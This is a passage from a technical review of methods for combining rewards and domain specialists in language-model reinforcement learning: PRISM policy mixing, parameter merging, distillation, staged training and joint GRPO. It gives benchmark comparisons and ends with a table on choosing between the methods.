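The weights still set how much of one reward the agent will give up for another. Liang and colleagues derive PRISM's mixture of policies from a weighted sum of the rewards, with the α values as weights, plus penalties for failing on any reward and for moving far from the current policy. With perfect training, mixing the policies would solve the same problem as training on the sum of the rewards and these penalties. If PRISM does better than a plain sum of the rewards, the reason must be easier training or the added penalties. PRISM also lets a developer change the weights after training.

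The policies are only partly separate because they share one network, though each adds its own learned prefix to the prompt. All of them learn from answers that the mixture generates, and every positive policy updates the shared network, so their gradients can still conflict.

Liang and colleagues compared PRISM with GRPO on the sum of the rewards, GRPO on their product, and GDPO, which normalises each reward separately. For science questions, an answer earned one reward for being correct and another for following the required format. Each cell below gives the percentage of GPQA answers that were correct, then the percentage in the required format.

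| Training | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.7 / 0.0 | 27.2 / 37.3 | 33.9 / 48.0 |
| GRPO, sum | 29.5 / 17.0 | 27.9 / 77.5 | 29.9 / 88.0 |
| GRPO, product | 30.8 / 27.7 | 27.9 / 38.0 | 28.8 / 84.8 |
| GDPO | 28.4 / 26.3 | 29.0 / 76.6 | 29.9 / 85.9 |
| PRISM | 33.0 / 81.3 | 29.2 / 88.0 | 31.9 / 88.2 |

PRISM beat the other methods on both components for all three models, but its only large gain was in format on the DeepSeek model. On Qwen2.5-3B, it cut the loss of accuracy from four points to two, a difference of about nine of GPQA's 448 questions. The published overall score for Qwen2.5-1.5B also doesn't match the table's other columns, and recalculating it from them reduces PRISM's lead over GDPO from 8.0 points to about 2.6.

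In the tool-calling test, a third reward encouraged longer reasoning. PRISM formatted 95.2 percent of its answers correctly and got 36.2 percent right, compared with 93.8 and 36.4 percent for GDPO, and 64.4 and 27.8 percent for GRPO trained on the sum of the rewards. On a more lenient accuracy measure that ignores formatting, PRISM scored 1.3 points higher than GDPO. When Liang and colleagues replaced the separate positive policies with a single shared one, strict accuracy fell by 1.8 points. In a third test, with learned scores for helpfulness and safety, PRISM did slightly better on both.

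Changing the weights can change which tool the model calls. When a user asked to buy two cinema tickets, the model called the purchase tool with most weight on correctness, but with most weight on format it wrote a well-formed call to the wrong tool, one that looks up show times. With three rewards, the model has to run four policies for every token. This made answers only about 5 percent slower on the test server, but the computation grows with each added reward.

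### Averaging the parameters

Developers can also combine trained models directly. *Rewarded soups* (2023) proposed fine-tuning one copy of a model for each reward and then interpolating between the copies' parameters. Later methods start from the shared original, θ0, and add a fraction of each specialist's change:

θ = θ0 + c1·(θ1 − θ0) + ... + cn·(θn − θ0)

A plain average of five specialists sets every coefficient c to 0.2. If only one specialist changed a parameter, the merged model keeps a fifth of that change. If two specialists moved a parameter in opposite directions, their changes partly cancel, so merging reintroduces a conflict that separate training had avoided.

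*To Mix or To Merge* tried several merging rules on its five specialists. Task arithmetic adds the specialists' changes and scales the total. TIES drops some of the changes and keeps those that agree in direction.

| Model | Following instructions (IFBench) | Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | Average of nine benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 38.44 | 52.00 | 47.96 |
| Specialist for each domain | 59.52 | 58.86 | 60.18 |
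| Plain average | 40.82 | 57.71 | 53.74 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.56 | 52.57 | 60.22 |
| TIES | 54.76 | 57.71 | 61.00 |
| Distillation | 59.18 | 58.86 | 61.57 |
| Joint training | 61.22 | 56.57 | 61.18 |

Plain averaging kept most of the gain in coding but only 11 percent of the gain in instruction following. Task arithmetic kept all of the gain in instruction following but only 8 percent of the gain in coding. Yet the average scores of task arithmetic and TIES differ by less than a point.

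How well merging works depends on the model and the tasks. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) found that a merged model kept 99.0 percent of the specialists' gains at 8 billion parameters and 87.3 percent at 1.7 billion. Across four models, merging kept 96.6 percent of the gains when the specialists covered mathematics, instruction following and database queries, but 87.9 percent when all three had learned similar interactive tasks. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) studies specialists that have moved far from their shared starting model, and uses merging only to prepare a student for distillation.

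### Distilling specialists into one student

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the specialists, which act as its teachers. In the version that many developers now use, the student writes an answer, and the specialist for that domain supplies the probability it would have given each token. The token's advantage is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

The advantage is +1.10 if the teacher gives a token a probability of 60% and the student gives it 20%, and −2.30 if the teacher gives it 5% and the student 50%. This token-level feedback can help with a task the student almost always fails, because a teacher can still correct each token when every answer in a group is wrong.

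Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) presents distillation as a solution to the "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. Xiaomi trained specialists separately with reinforcement learning, then distilled them into one student. If no specialist was better than the student's own earlier version, that version counts as the best teacher.

| Benchmark | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
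|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, difficult prompts | 50.0 | 50.0 | 54.1 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

Xiaomi claims that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance in every domain. That is roughly true for mathematics and software repair. But the student gained only a third of the teacher's lead in web research, and its creative writing got worse, so some trade-off between domains remained. The table doesn't include a jointly trained model, so we can't tell from it whether joint training would have hurt performance more.

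Other developers have used the same approach with more teachers. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) lists more than ten for DeepSeek-V4. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes twelve, and *Motif 3* (2026) describes seven. MiMo-V2-Flash's developers add an ordinary reward to the teacher's signal by default, but the Solar and Motif developers leave it out. Without that reward, training doesn't encourage the student to do better than its teachers, which the Solar report describes as a deliberate trade-off.

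Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) found in *No Pain, More Gain* that distillation can fail to fully recover some teachers' skills, and that the student's starting point strongly affects the result. So when the student falls behind in one domain during training, they merge in more of the changes from that domain's specialist.

*Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also combined merging with distillation, using five specialist models for tasks with images. The original model averaged 58.1 over the five domains, and using the best specialist in each domain gave an average of 70.9. Merging the specialists with equal weights reached 67.6 without further training, and 50 updates of distillation raised this to 69.8. A merge with carefully tuned weights started higher but ended at the same score after distillation. Distillation that started from the original model reached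 only 67.7 after 200 updates.

The share of prompts given to each domain also acts as a weight. When Chang and colleagues gave more prompts to the domains with the largest gaps, the visual question answering score rose by 0.8 points, the science and mathematics score fell by 1.0, and the average barely changed. Each result comes from a single run, and repeating an evaluation can change a domain's score by up to 0.7 points.

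A simpler form of distillation may work about as well. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the student on successful answers that the teachers had already written. Averaged over four models and two sets of tasks, this recovered 97.0 percent of the specialists' gains, compared with 97.4 percent when the student wrote the answers itself. For the 8-billion-parameter model, having the student write the answers took 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours of training, not counting the one-time work of generating the teachers' answers.

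Fine-tuning takes less compute, but it risks weakening the student's other abilities when the teachers are much larger than the student. Xie and colleagues used 8-billion-parameter teachers to train a 1.7-billion-parameter student on interactive tasks. Fine-tuning recovered 99.3 percent of the teachers' gains, while the more compute-intensive method recovered 73.3 percent. However, scores outside the training tasks fell by 14.8 points with fine-tuning and by 3.3 points with the other method.

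### Training on one domain after another

A developer can avoid blending rewards by training one model in stages. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained models of 8 and 14 billion parameters on human preferences first, then on following instructions, mathematics, programming and software repair. They used stages partly because software can check a mathematical answer far faster than it can run and test a program, and because separate stages allow different settings for each domain.

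During the programming stage, mathematics has a weight of zero, so the reward doesn't penalize a decline in mathematical ability. Wang and colleagues nevertheless report that later stages rarely lowered earlier scores, and argue that reinforcement learning resists forgetting. Over the whole sequence, their 14-billion-parameter model gained 11.5 points on LiveCodeBench v6 and 2.2 on AIME 2025. Their main results compare the model with its starting point and with other developers' models, so they don't show how much training in stages contributed. A joint run from the same starting point could have gained as much.

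NVIDIA's next report, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), describes more interference. Strict instruction following conflicted with human preferences, and the best order of stages depended on the model. The developers trained domains that did not conflict together, and used distillation to recover scores that had fallen in earlier stages. The need to recover these scores suggests that forgetting does occur.

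*Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Wu, Yang et al., 2026) reports a similar risk between two other domains, instruction following and tool use. Training a 4-billion-parameter model only to follow instructions lowered its tool-use score by 9.8 points, and the drop grew as training continued. A developer who trained instruction following after tool use might therefore undo some of the tool-use training.

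### Comparisons with joint training

Wu and colleagues also compared merging, distillation and joint GRPO directly, using the same data for five domains and two Qwen3 models.

| Model | 4B: AIME 2026 | 4B: IFBench | 4B: average of eight | 8B: AIME 2026 | 8B: IFBench | 8B: average of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.1 | 30.3 | 57.0 | 14.6 | 25.9 | 42.0 |
| Specialists | 58.4 | 49.0 | 63.9 | 39.9 | 42.8 | 53.8 |
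| Merged | 61.6 | 41.0 | 63.7 | 43.3 | 37.0 | 53.7 |
| Joint | 59.0 | 39.8 | 62.3 | 47.2 | 37.9 | 54.6 |
| Distilled | 57.5 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 41.0 | 42.8 | 53.2 |

Joint training, merging and distillation have average scores within 1.4 points of each other on each model. But joint training left instruction following 9.2 and 4.9 points below the specialists on the two models, and merging left it about as far behind. Distillation came within 1.7 points of the specialist on the smaller model and matched it on the larger one.

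The joint model's shortfall may be due more to a lack of instruction-following prompts than to interference. These made up only 19 percent of the joint run's prompts, and training on the other domains did not improve instruction following. For the same number of instruction prompts, the joint run learned about as fast as the specialist. A larger share might therefore have closed part of the gap, though it might also have weakened another domain. In *To Mix or To Merge*, the joint model beat the specialist on the same benchmark, so joint training does not always weaken instruction following.

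The mathematics results favour joint training. The 8-billion-parameter joint model beat the mathematics specialist by 6.5 points on AIME 2025 and 7.3 on AIME 2026, although it was trained on fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 versus 38,400). Training on science and coding apparently improved its mathematics too. A student model that only imitates the mathematics specialist would miss most of this benefit.

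Joint training also used less computation. For the 4-billion-parameter model, it took 3,042 GPU hours, compared with 5,220 for the five specialists. Merging the specialists added only minutes, while distillation added 741 GPU hours. In *To Mix or To Merge*, joint training similarly took 58.3 percent of the GPU hours used for specialists plus distillation.

In the experiments by Xie and colleagues, joint training recovered 98.6 percent of the specialists' gains, slightly more than either form of distillation and clearly more than merging, which recovered 92.3 percent. It also did the least harm outside the training domains, where scores fell by 1.1 points. Both figures are averages over many benchmarks, so joint training could still have weakened a single ability.

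Separate training makes later changes easier. Xie and colleagues point out that a new training recipe for one domain may require retuning the whole joint run, whereas a developer with separate specialists can retrain one and combine them again. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) combines specialists layer by layer with a formula instead of further training, so a developer can add another specialist without retraining the rest.

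### Choosing a route

The comparisons with joint reinforcement learning used models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger models. "Controlled" in the table means that the methods being compared started from the same models.

| Situation | Better choice | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| No specialists exist yet, and most tasks help each other | Joint training | Controlled, three studies |
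| One task gets no help from the others and falls short in a joint run | Distil a specialist for it, or first try giving it more prompts | Controlled for distillation, in one study of two models; inferred for more prompts |
| Specialists with different skills exist and share a starting model | Merge them, then distil briefly if one skill falls short | Controlled, but merging is weaker for small models and overlapping tasks |
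| Practice requires slow interaction with live environments | Fine-tune on the specialists' successful answers | Controlled, one study |
| Domains differ greatly in answer length or checking time | Train in sequence and retest earlier domains after every stage | Developers' reports, without a joint-training control |
| One domain's data or rewards change often | Keep separate specialists and recombine them | Practical argument, not tested |
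| Several rewards score the same answer, and users want different balances | Mix policies, as PRISM does | Controlled against blended rewards, by one team on models of up to 3 billion parameters |
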